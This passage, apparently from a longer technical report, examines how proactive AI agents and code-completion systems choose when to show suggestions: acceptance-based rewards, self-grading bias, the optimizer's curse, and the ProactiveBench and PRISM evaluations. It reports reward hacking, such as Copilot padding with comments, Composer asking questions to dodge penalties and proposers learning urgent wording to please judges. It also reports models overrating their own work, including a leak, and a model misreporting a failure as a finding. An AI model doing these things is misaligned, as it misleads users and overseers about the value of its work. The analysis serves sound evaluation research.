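Microsoft gave the grader separate instructions for judging silence. When the example contained an edit, the model could still earn the reward by staying silent if the grader scored that choice at least 0.5 out of 1. A suggested edit needed a score of 0.8. The team found that being lenient towards silence in ambiguous cases produced models that performed better with real users.

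The display rules matter too. In one live test, Microsoft kept the model the same but stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in a different form. Users dismissed 22% fewer suggestions, with no significant change in the number they accepted.

### Why acceptance is a flawed target

Suppose one suggestion adds a closing bracket, saves a second and has a 90% chance of acceptance. Another writes a whole function, saves a minute and has a 30% chance. Cursor's simplified reward gives the bracket an expected score of 0.65 and the function 0.05. But the bracket saves 0.9 seconds on average and the function saves 18 seconds, ignoring reading time. A model trained on that reward would learn to prefer short, safe suggestions.

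According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025), Copilot's code completion was originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to measure *accepted and retained characters* as well, the amount of suggested text that users accept and keep. But an early model trained with reinforcement learning then padded its completions with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary commentary.

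Mozannar and colleagues also found that using acceptance as the reward for choosing what to display can reduce the quality of suggestions. Predicting acceptance accurately is therefore not enough to make a good judge.

Programmers sometimes accept code before checking it and delete it later. When Microsoft tested its new model without the accompanying editor changes, the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly, but the number of characters still in the code 30 seconds after acceptance fell by 13%. With the editor changes, the fall was only 3% and not significant. Earlier in the project, the team had suspected that users were accepting the promising start of an incomplete suggestion, then rewriting or removing it.

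Even code that survives may not have saved time. De Moor and colleagues cite research linking acceptance rates to how productive programmers feel. They also cite an experiment from early 2025 in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A personal agent trained on acceptance could similarly learn to make flattering proposals that feel helpful but aren't, such as praising a user's draft and offering to send it unchanged.

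Rejections are also unreliable. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) counted "blind" rejections, which came within 0.3 seconds, usually before the programmer could have read the suggestion. They made up 8.7% of rejections when suggestions appeared without a delay and 0.36% when the system adapted the delay to the user's responses. A judge trained on the rejections collected without a delay would misclassify some badly timed suggestions as bad ideas.

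Whether edits stay in the code is a better training target, though models can still learn to exploit it. Cursor now also uses live feedback to train Composer, its programming agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) reports that the agent's edits became 2.3% more likely to stay in the code and that users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. At one point, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A personal agent penalized for rejected proposals could also learn to ask questions instead, which would still take up the user's attention.

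### Learning about hidden suggestions

Like the hospital alert filters, a completion filter gets no feedback on the suggestions it hides. JetBrains therefore had to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased training data for new ones. This made the product noticeably worse for the users involved, so the company could collect only a small dataset.

In the study by Al Awad and colleagues, a user's recent acceptance rate was the strongest predictor of whether they would accept the next suggestion. After several rejections, a filter that relies on this rate may hide more suggestions, which leaves the user fewer chances to accept one and raise the rate again.

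Code editors can recover some of the missing information because programmers usually go on to write the code themselves. Microsoft replays recorded editing sessions and uses the programmer's next edit as the correct answer. This shows what a useful suggestion would have contained, but not whether the programmer would have wanted to see it. A personal agent often has no later user action to compare with its proposal. If it doesn't mention an expiring subscription and the user does nothing, the user may have wanted to renew it, wanted it to lapse or forgotten about it.

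The most direct remedy is to show a small random sample of the suggestions the filter would hide. If the system shows 5% of them, each user response represents 20 such suggestions, so the designer can estimate how many good ones the filter is hiding. The sample has to be random because responses to suggestions just below the threshold are weak evidence about those far below it. Reinforcement learning already includes some random variation, but once a model almost always stays silent in a situation, it gets almost no new evidence about that situation.

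Showing a random sample of the hidden suggestions works well for a product with millions of users. In the office worker example, the filter hides 33.4 of the agent's 40 daily ideas, including one good one. Showing a random 5% of the hidden ideas would add about 1.7 proposals and take two and a half minutes of the user's time a day, but would reveal a good one only about every 20 days. The agent could limit the sample to harmless suggestions and show them at natural breaks, but it would learn nothing about the urgent or sensitive ones.

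### A few proposals a day

At 6.6 proposals a day, the office worker's agent would need almost a year to collect as many responses as Al Awad and colleagues used for their small filter. Testing a change would also be slow. A designer would need about 400 proposals under each version to reliably detect a rise in acceptance from 45% to 55%, which for a single user would take about two months per version. By then, the user's work and preferences may have changed.

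These proposals also have less in common with one another than code completions do. The response to a completion in one Python file can help predict the response to another, but accepting a flight warning reveals little about whether the same person wants a folder tidied. The result may also take days to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect longer agent tasks to give less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

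Pooling responses from many users would give the agent more data, but people want different things. Some Copilot users told GitHub that its suggestions came too eagerly, while others wanted them immediately and continuously. When de Moor and colleagues examined their classifiers' mistakes, they found that acceptance was often a matter of personal taste. A shared judge could learn what most people find useful, and the agent could then use each user's few responses to adjust the threshold for that user. Microsoft is adding a way to condition its model on preferences for how frequent and how large suggestions should be.

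Pooling is also harder to justify when the training data contains private messages and appointments. JetBrains had a promising classifier that read the user's code, but did not test it on live users, partly because such a model could reveal sensitive information from its training data. A filter that uses only behaviour, like the one Al Awad and colleagues built, avoids much of this risk, but it cannot be used to judge whether an idea is good. Many personal agents therefore ask a language model to score each proposal, which requires no past responses.

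## Models grading their own work: how far the proposer can be its own judge

A language model can score a proposal without any record of the user's past responses. Gumbo uses the same model that wrote the proposal, which is the easiest choice because that model has already read the emails and files behind the idea and the designer does not have to build a second system.

There are three reasons to distrust the scores a model gives its own ideas. It may rate its own work too highly. The mistake that led it to a bad idea can also make that idea look good to it. And when an agent picks the highest-scoring of many ideas, the winner's score is usually too high, even if the scoring is unbiased.

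### Favouring its own work

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports an early test of self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote the other one.

All three models favoured their own summaries more than quality could justify. Suppose GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 picks its own over GPT-4's 60% of the time. If both judged fairly, these shares would add up to 100%, so at least one model must be overrating itself. In the experiment, the shares added up to more than 100% for every pair of models.

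GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, and self-preference rose in line with this ability across the versions. That does not prove recognition causes the preference. But when the researchers swapped the labels on summaries from one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came to prefer the summary falsely labelled as theirs. Swapping the labels in the other collection had no clear effect.

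Newer models still show self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models in several languages, measured how much more each judge favoured answers from its own model or model family than human raters did. It then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges, to correct for preferences that all models share. Most judges still favoured answers from their own model or family after this correction.

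A model's score also depends on how the designer asks for it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action in different settings. In one, the user asked for a review of the action in a new conversation. In another, the action was in the model's own earlier reply, and the user asked for a rating as a follow-up. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct in the follow-up, especially if they had actually produced it.

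Self-grading raised the ratings of bad work most. In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated them, and the researchers ran the project's tests to see which fixes worked. When the model rated its fix in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in a follow-up message, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. A prompt that asks for five suggestions with a score for each uses the same-reply format, which did worst.

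In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of its own leak of confidential documents 0 out of 10 in the original conversation, but 9 or 10 in a new one. Shifts in the opposite direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

Simply telling a model that it had written a piece of code made little difference to its rating, usually less than half a point out of 10. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found a more consistent effect. All ten judges gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. Compared with unlabelled text, six of them gave higher scores to text labelled as their own and lower scores to text labelled as another model's. Both findings can hold if labels have a consistent but small effect. The judging tasks also differed, since one concerned security risks in code and the other included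 qualities such as originality.

A designer can avoid this problem by leaving out the labels. Without them, the judges in the second study still showed some self-preference on average, but it disappeared when the researchers excluded two judges that were poor at telling good text from bad.

### Favouritism or a hard question

Poor judgement can look like favouritism. A model that cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one will pick its own wrong answer over a correct one about half the time, even if it has no bias towards its own work.

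Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two. They took questions the judge had answered badly and replaced its answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, self-preference isn't the cause.

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in those studies, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

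What remained was larger in more capable models. The table shows the results for six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, on open-ended requests for help:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
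| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model did little better than chance. The largest chose its own answer over a better one less than half as often as the smallest did, but self-preference accounted for about half of those choices. A panel of three other models decided which answers were better, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been the panel's errors.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found a similar pattern using tasks where the researchers could check which answer was right, instead of relying on such a panel. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they favoured their own answers more than weaker models did.

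A personal agent with a stronger model should therefore make fewer bad proposals, but the model's own scores may be a poor way to find the ones that remain.

### The same mistake twice

A judge with no self-preference can still repeat the proposer's mistake. Suppose the office worker's agent converts the delayed flight's arrival to the wrong time zone, concludes that the worker will miss the client meeting, and proposes a warning. When the agent scores that proposal, it may make the same error and rate the warning as urgent. Scoring the proposal in a new conversation does not help if the model gets the conversion wrong every time.

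In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. One model, GPT-6 Astra, made a mistake of this kind while running an experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that missed the faulty setting would probably have rated the finding as important.

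Taste can cause the same problem. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart that was too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one. A model that doesn't treat crowding as a fault when drawing a chart may not penalize it when scoring the chart.

The results from Roytburg and colleagues also suggest a limit to using a second model. Judges often voted for other models' wrong answers on questions the judges had got wrong themselves. A second model therefore helps most when it can do the task the first one failed.

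Other mistakes come from missing information. If the client cancelled the meeting by phone, the mailbox won't show it, and any model that reads the mailbox will think the flight is a problem. Two judges have *correlated errors* when they tend to overrate and underrate the same ideas. A correlation of 1 means their errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means there is no such relationship. Models from different companies can have highly correlated errors because they read the same incomplete record.

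### Why the top score is too high

Even a judge with no self-preference and no consistent blind spots will overrate the idea it selects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to be worth less than estimated. This *optimizer's curse* applies even when the estimates are right on average.

Suppose an agent has 20 ideas, each of which would save the user one minute but take 1.5 minutes to deal with. Showing any of them would waste half a minute of the user's time, so the agent should stay silent. It scores each idea by estimating the net gain in minutes. Its errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one minute, so about two thirds of its scores are within a minute of the truth.

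The ideas are equally good, so the one with the largest error in its favour gets the highest score. The largest of 20 errors like these is 1.87 minutes on average, so the agent will expect its top-scoring idea to save the user 1.37 minutes, although it will actually lose them half a minute.

The average overstatement grows with the number of ideas, from 0.85 with three ideas, the example Smith and Winkler use, to 2.16 with the office agent's 40 daily ideas. An agent that generates more proposals therefore needs to be more sceptical of its top score.

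A second judge can check the winner. If its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, it has no reason to overrate that idea in particular, and on average it will correctly score it at −0.5. If its errors have the same spread but a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's, it will repeat 60% of the overstatement, or about 1.1 minutes. The winner will then still look worth showing:

| Judge | Average score for the winning idea (minutes) | How often it would score above zero |
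|---|---|---|
| The judge that picked it | +1.37 | More than 99% |
| A second judge with correlated errors (0.6) | +0.62 | About 76% |
| A second judge with independent errors | −0.50 | About 31% |

The independent judge is right on average, but its own errors still lead it to pass the bad idea almost a third of the time. The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption. An agent's designer could estimate the real figure by having both judges score the same proposals and measuring their errors against what the user wanted.

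The independent judge's advantage depends on how the agent uses it. If it too scores all 20 ideas and the agent picks the one with the highest score, that score will also be 1.87 minutes too high. Averaging the scores of two judges with a correlation of 0.6 before picking a winner still leaves the top score about 1.67 minutes too high, and averaging a hundred such judges would only reduce that to about 1.45.

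Real ideas differ in value, and the top score is overstated less as their true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to some of their figures. If the true values of the 20 ideas vary as much as the judge's errors, the top score is about 1.32 minutes too high instead of 1.87, and the chosen idea is also 1.32 minutes better than the average idea. Picking the top score is still a good way to choose among ideas, but the score is an unreliable guide to whether the winner is worth an interruption.

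### What the proposer knows

A separate judge can also make things worse if it has less information than the proposer. By the time an agent suggests a new meeting time, it may have learned from the client's last ten emails that the client never takes calls on Fridays. A judge that receives only the suggestion and the calendar could reject a good idea or approve a bad one. Claude Code's permission judges likewise made many more mistakes about job cancellations when they could not see the results of earlier commands.

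A model that picks its own work may also be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, and that better answers justified much of the self-preference of capable models. If a model's answer is better in 70% of comparisons, an accurate judge will choose it 70% of the time.

*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes a chatbot that decides when to speak as well as what to say. While other people talk, it generates a stream of unspoken thoughts, scores how strong a reason it has to express each one, and speaks only if the reason is strong enough. The scoring is based on a study of how 24 people decide whether to voice a thought.

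*Interacting with Thoughtful AI* (2025), a later paper that summarises the work, reports that people preferred the Inner Thoughts version in 82% of conversations. In a technical evaluation, that version also did better than the comparison system at taking turns appropriately, staying coherent, keeping people engaged and adapting to the conversation.

The comparison system only predicted who should speak next, so it may take a turn even when it has nothing useful to add. An agent that forms a thought first can stay silent in that case. The result therefore supports judging the specific contribution and not just the moment, but it doesn't show that the proposer judges better than a separate model would. ProactiveBench, a test of proactive agents, compares the two more directly. People in a conversation also expect others to speak, so an unneeded remark there is probably less disruptive than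 a notification during other work.

### Changing the context or the model

The best-supported remedy, and one of the simplest, is to present the action to the same model for review in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that this largely avoids the bias they measured. Their experiments kept the action constant and changed only how the model received it, so differences in the action's quality cannot explain the result. However, they used short, simple tasks, and the effect could differ in an agent that has been running for days.

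A new conversation uses more computing power because the model has to reread the relevant material. The designer also has to choose what to include. For the flight warning, that could be the airline's email and the calendar entry, but not the agent's argument for showing the warning. Claude Code's judge likewise does not receive the agent's explanations.

Having the judge reason longer is a less reliable remedy. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned at length before deciding. But Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit after controlling for hard questions. Khullar and colleagues varied how much one model could reason about the risks in its own code and found no consistent effect on its bias.

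Using a judge from a different model family should reduce favouritism, since *PRIMEAPE* found that judges prefer answers from related models as well as their own. Khullar and colleagues also found the bias much weaker, and often absent, when a model judged another model's work. But if most apparent self-preference reflects difficulty with the question, as Roytburg and colleagues found, changing families will remove only a small part of the error unless the new judge is better at the task. For a personal agent, changing families may also mean sending private email to a second company.

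Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples that another model or a person produced. Khullar and colleagues found that such tests can miss the weakness of asking for the rating as a follow-up. On these examples, the model distinguished working code from broken code 99% of the time, whether it was asked for the rating as a follow-up or in a new conversation. The weakness appeared only when the model judged work it had just produced. A designer should therefore test the judge on the agent's own proposals.

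### Separating the generator from the evaluator

In a 2026 engineering account, Anthropic describes an engineer's attempts to have Claude design web pages and build whole applications with little help, and what it takes to make a separate judge useful. When agents evaluated their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when it was plainly mediocre. This was worst for design, where no test can determine whether a page is good.

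The engineer split the work between a generator, which wrote the page, and an evaluator, which opened it in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique. The generator then used the critique to produce another version. A run lasted 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

Even when separated from the generator, the evaluator tended to rate text and designs from other language models generously, because it was a language model itself. But the engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the generator judge its own work strictly. The generator could then fix the specific faults the evaluator found.

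Making the evaluator sceptical took several rounds of work. In early tests of applications, it found real faults, decided they did not matter and approved the work anyway. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read its records for decisions they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions to correct them. They also set a minimum score for each criterion, and work that fell short on any one of them failed.

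The engineer made the evaluator's task more specific by replacing the question of whether a design was beautiful with four criteria: overall design, originality, technical execution and ease of use. The engineer also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores. Criteria for a personal agent's proposal could include whether an email or file supports it, whether it names a specific action, and whether the user has already dismissed something similar. Ordinary software could check the last one without a model.

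In one comparison, the engineer asked for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced a game that did not respond to the controls. The full system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that was playable but still had faults. The full system also had a planner that expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. However, the records show that the evaluator found specific faults the generator had missed.

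When the engineer moved to a newer version of Claude, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the generator could do reliably on its own, but it remained useful for harder ones. A personal agent could similarly skip the evaluator for simple subscription reminders and use it for suggestions that depend on what an email implies but doesn't state.

A critic that looks for faults can also reject too much, as Claude Code's overcautious first check did. Anthropic's evaluator could be strict because the generator could fix a rejected page and try again. If a personal agent drops every proposal in which a critic finds a fault, the user will miss some good but imperfect ones.

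### Comparing proposals with one another

A judge can compare two proposals instead of scoring each one. This avoids having to decide what a score of 7 means, but the order in which the judge reads the proposals can affect the result. In 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of two summaries. GPT-3.5 did so 58% of the time and Llama 2 89% of the time. These models are now old, but an agent can still easily check for this effect by asking for each comparison in both orders, and it can treat a reversal as a tie.

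Comparing outputs can also make a model more likely to favour its own. When the models in those experiments saw only one summary at a time, they were worse at recognising their own, and Llama 2 gave similar scores to each summary regardless of its source.

This matters less if the agent wrote all the proposals, because a judge that adds the same bonus to each will still rank them correctly. But the bonus will push more of them over the threshold for showing a proposal to the user. The bonus may also vary, which would distort the ranking, since Khullar and colleagues found that it was larger for bad work.

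Comparing proposals can help an agent decide which idea to show first, but one idea will always win, even if all 20 are poor. To decide whether to show any of them, the agent needs another test, such as a comparison with showing nothing.

### Correcting scores with the user's verdicts

Smith and Winkler used a form of statistics called hierarchical Bayesian analysis to correct for the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that an overlapping paper published a year after theirs did the same. The method treats a score as evidence about an idea's value and combines it with what is known about similar ideas. In a simple case, this means moving each score towards the average:

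corrected score = average + w × (score − average)

The weight w is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in value. If V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the ideas' true values and E is the variance of the judge's errors, then w = V / (V + E).

Suppose the average idea loses the user half a minute, and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of one minute. Then w is one half. The highest-scoring of 20 ideas will score about 2.14 minutes on average, which the formula corrects to 0.82 minutes, its average true value. The idea is still worth showing, but by a much smaller margin than its uncorrected score.

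Using the same w for every idea keeps them in the same order, but the correction can change the order if the judge is less reliable about some kinds of idea than others. Suppose the agent scores a subscription reminder at 1.0 minutes, with a typical error of 0.3, and a plan to reorganise the user's week at 1.6, with a typical error of 1.5. With the same average and spread of true values as before, the corrected scores are about 0.9 for the reminder and 0.1 for the plan, so the agent should show the reminder first.

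The agent can make this correction using the user's past verdicts. If the user wanted only 50 of the last 100 proposals that the judge scored at 80%, the agent should treat the next score of 80% as about 50%. With 100 verdicts, that estimate is accurate to about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The office worker's agent would need at least 15 days to collect that many, and much longer if few proposals score 80%.

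The user may know things that aren't in the mailbox, such as a phone call that cancelled a meeting, so their verdicts can expose mistakes that every model reading the mailbox would share. However, these verdicts cover only the proposals the agent showed, and the user approves some out of habit. Anthropic's engineer used a few careful verdicts to work out why the evaluator was wrong and rewrite its instructions. This needs less data than a statistical correction, but somebody has to read the records.

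### Learning to please the judge

A separate judge becomes less useful if the designer trains the proposer to get high scores from it. A score is the proposal's real value plus the judge's error, and the proposer can raise the score by increasing either one.

Suppose a judge slightly overrates proposals that sound urgent. Quoting the airline's email makes the flight warning more useful and raises its score by 0.3, while adding "before it's too late" raises the score by 0.8 without making the warning more useful. Training reinforces whatever earns the higher score, so the proposer will learn to add the phrase more readily than the evidence. Soon it will use urgent language even for minor proposals, such as tidying a folder, and the judge will give high scores to proposals the user does not want.

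The proposer can learn this because a fixed judge makes the same mistake every time. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but training reinforces consistent ones. A judge from another model family may start with errors unrelated to the proposer's, but training will still steer the proposer towards proposals the judge overrates. The proposer's scores will then rise even if its proposals stop improving.

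GitHub's code completion tool, Copilot, padded its suggestions with comments when it was rewarded for code that users kept. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression and doesn't establish how the model came to behave that way.

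A judge can influence a proposer even without training. Anthropic's engineer gave the generator the same criteria as the evaluator, and a phrase calling the best designs "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. Scores generally rose from round to round, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also tended to get more complicated as the generator responded to the critiques.

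A designer can detect this by using a second judge only for occasional checks and keeping it out of training, so that the proposer doesn't learn to exploit it too. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the second judge's scores stay level or fall, the proposer is probably exploiting the training judge's errors. Regular verdicts from users are a better check. Cursor also trains its models on them directly, although a proposer can learn to exploit those verdicts too.

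An agent can also exploit its judge by rewording and resubmitting a rejected proposal. If it submits 20 versions, one may pass by mistake, even though the idea has not improved. The gate should therefore count all the versions as one proposal and reconsider it only if the facts have changed or the agent has fixed a specific fault.

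## ProactiveBench: a separate gate against an agent that gates itself

ProactiveBench tests whether an agent offers help when people want it and stays silent when they don't. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which was built from recordings of people's computer use. Other researchers have since used it to compare two designs, one in which the agent itself decides whether to speak and one in which a separate gate decides.

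The recordings cover keyboard and mouse input, browsing and clipboard contents. A language model turned them into short descriptions of events, such as a user searching for a tutorial or opening a program. The test set has 233 events from six coding and six writing sessions. After each event, the agent either proposes a task or stays silent.

No user is present during the test, so a grader model decides whether the user would have accepted the agent's choice. To train it, Lu and colleagues collected proposals from nine language models. Three annotators accepted or rejected each proposal, or marked that the events called for no help. The grader was trained on 1,640 of these examples and agreed with the annotators' majority on 110 of another 120.

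The grader judged all 60 proposals in this check correctly, but only 50 of the 60 silences. It can assess a proposal directly, but to assess a silence it has to work out whether there was anything useful to say.

Without this training, GPT-4o was useless as a grader because it approved 119 of the 120 examples, including all 30 proposals made when the user needed no help. A designer who asks an ordinary model whether a proposal is worth showing could end up with a gate that lets nearly everything through. About a hundred examples with human verdicts were enough to reveal the problem.

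### Speaking at almost every event

When acting as agents, the early models made proposals almost all the time, although they were instructed to offer help only when necessary. GPT-4o's published percentages correspond to 216 proposals in 227 scored events. The grader accepted 104 of those proposals and rejected 112. GPT-4o-mini offered a quick-start guide to a user who had only opened a code editor.

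Lu and colleagues summarise performance with the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. GPT-4o's precision of 48% and recall of 98% give an F1 of 65%. In the office example, the filter has a precision of 45% and a recall of 75%, for an F1 of 57%. Showing all 40 ideas gives a precision of 10% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 18%.

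F1 gives no credit for correct silences. ProactiveBench also counts a need as missed only if the agent says nothing, so a useless proposal when the user needs help lowers precision but not recall. An agent that makes a proposal at every event therefore has 100% recall, and if the grader accepts half its proposals, its F1 is 67%. The best model Lu and colleagues trained for the task on thousands of simulated events had 100% recall and an F1 of 66.5%.

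In another test, the grader acted as a judge by giving the agent feedback on each draft proposal, which the agent could then revise or withdraw. GPT-4o withdrew too many proposals. Its recall fell from 98% to 57%, while the share of its proposals that the grader rejected fell only from 52% to 45%. GPT-4o-mini, which had initially made more bad proposals, improved its F1 from 52% to 59%.

When GPT-4o could make up to three proposals at a time, the rejected share fell to 36%, because the grader counted a set as a success if it accepted any one of them. The score doesn't include the time a user would spend reading the others.

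### PRISM: estimating need and acceptance separately

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan et al., 2026) describes a system that estimates both the probability that the user needs help at this moment (p_need) and the probability that the user would accept the offer (p_accept). These can differ because people sometimes accept help they don't need, and may reject a poor proposal even when they need help.

PRISM's threshold has the same form as LookOut's, C / (B + C). Here C is the cost of a false alarm, C_FA, and B is the cost of a miss, C_FN, multiplied by the probability of need. PRISM speaks when:

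p_accept > C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a miss. If the probability that the user needs help is 0.8, the threshold is 1/2.6, or 0.38. If that probability is 0.1, the threshold is 1/1.2, or 0.83. A proposal with a 60% chance of acceptance would therefore reach the user in the first case but not the second.

A fast first pass produces both estimates. If the chance of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold (between 0.28 and 0.48 for a threshold of 0.38), PRISM reasons about the proposal at greater length before deciding. This is meant to limit the extra computation to cases where it could change the decision.

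In one experiment, about 11% of events needed the slow pass. Using it only for those events raised F1 from 83.1% to 88.2% and the 95th-percentile delay from 176 to 196 milliseconds. Using it for every event took 312 milliseconds and gave an F1 of 86.8%. The time saving is better supported than the F1 gain, because another table in the paper gives an F1 of 84.4% for the same settings, not 88.2%.

Fu and colleagues describe PRISM's score of 86.6% in the main comparison as a 20-point improvement over the model that Lu and colleagues had trained. But they copied the older models' scores from the earlier paper and graded PRISM differently, by a majority vote of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 83.3%, is a fairer comparison because it had the same graders, decided for itself when to speak, and had supplied PRISM's training examples.

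The published percentages for these two systems correspond to the following counts:

| | Proposals accepted | Proposals rejected | Correct silences | Wrong silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, gating itself | 157 | 60 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM | 178 | 53 | 0 | 2 |

PRISM spoke at 231 of the 233 events, and the graders disagreed with both of its silences. When human volunteers did the grading, the percentages again imply that it spoke at 227 of 229 events. PRISM made better proposals than DeepSeek-R1 without holding back any bad ones, so the main comparison is weak evidence for the gate.

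The gate did respond when Fu and colleagues raised the penalty for a false alarm from 0.25 to 1.2 times the penalty for a miss. Recall fell from 100% to 90%, and the share of proposals rejected fell from 30% to 23%.

### When the estimates are unreliable

Fu and colleagues also tested three gates on the base model, Qwen3-8B, before any training or calibration:

| Threshold | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
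| Fixed at 0.5 | 92% | 81% |
| Set by the two costs | 39% | 47% |
| Set by the costs and the estimated need | 72% | 70% |

The simplest rule performed best, which Fu and colleagues attribute to poor calibration. A gate that uses the estimated need has a second source of error, because a wrong estimate moves the threshold. If the true probability of need is 0.8 but the model estimates 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.38 to 0.83 and blocks most good proposals.

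Calibration may not fully explain the result, because in the test the gate that uses only the costs missed far more than the one that also uses the probability of need. With the same costs, it should miss no more. A probability cannot exceed 1, so including need in the formula can raise the threshold but never lower it, and the gate that leaves it out should let the agent speak at least as often.

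An appendix gives a different formula for the threshold in the code, p_need × C_FN / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN). This threshold rises with need when it should fall, and it would produce the order in the table. If the researchers used it in this test, the cost-based gates failed partly because of the formula. The results of the experiment that varied the costs fit the correct formula, so it is unclear which formula produced which results.

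After training, calibration made a smaller difference. Fu and colleagues rescaled the model's probabilities, which reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 21.5 to 12.2 percentage points for need and from 13.2 to 7.4 for acceptance. In the main calibration test, this kind of rescaling raised F1 from 85.1% to 86.6%.

In the same test, ignoring need and using only the chance of acceptance reduced F1 to 63%. This drop seems to support having two estimates, but it is hard to reconcile with the main result, because a system that already makes proposals at 231 events can add only two more, which could not lower its score that much.

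A new personal agent has no record to check its probability estimates against, so a fixed threshold is a reasonable place to start. The designer can switch to a cost-based threshold once the user's verdicts show that the estimates are reliable.

### A gate that decides before the proposal exists

PRISM uses one model for both the proposal and the probabilities. Liu and colleagues separate the two jobs completely, with a small activity model that controls whether the system calls a language model at all.

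The controller represents a session as a graph that links each event to the files, applications, web pages and searches involved. If a user keeps returning to one script, all those events link to the same node. The controller scores whether the current event warrants help and how relevant each linked item is. If the event scores at least 0.5, a language model receives the recent history and a ranked list of up to 20 items, and writes a proposal.

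Liu and colleagues tested the same controller with 14 language models, using the grader that Lu and colleagues had trained. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Who decides when to speak | List of relevant items | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | None | 61.3% |
| Nobody: the model writes at every event | From the controller | 70.7% |
| The controller | Random items | 65.4% |
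| The controller | From the controller | 74.0% |

The full system beat the models that gated themselves by 12.7 points on average. The gain ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-5.4 to 26.1 for Qwen2-7B, a small model from 2024. But the self-gating models also lacked the list of items, the instructions for using it and three worked examples. Supplying all of these and asking for a proposal at every event accounted for about 9.5 of the 12.7 points. The controller's choice of when to speak added the other 3.2.

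The comparison with random items probably exaggerates the value of a good list. The prompt told the model to build its proposal around the first item, so a random list could mislead it more than having no list.

In the cleanest test of separating the gate from the agent, Liu and colleagues took the published outputs of two models trained by Lu and colleagues, deleted the proposals at events the controller scored below 0.5, and changed nothing else. F1 rose by 1.4 points for one model and 0.9 for the other. In use, this gate would also have avoided 25% and 21% of the language model calls. For someone bothered by interruptions, the small gain in F1 might understate the value of that reduction.

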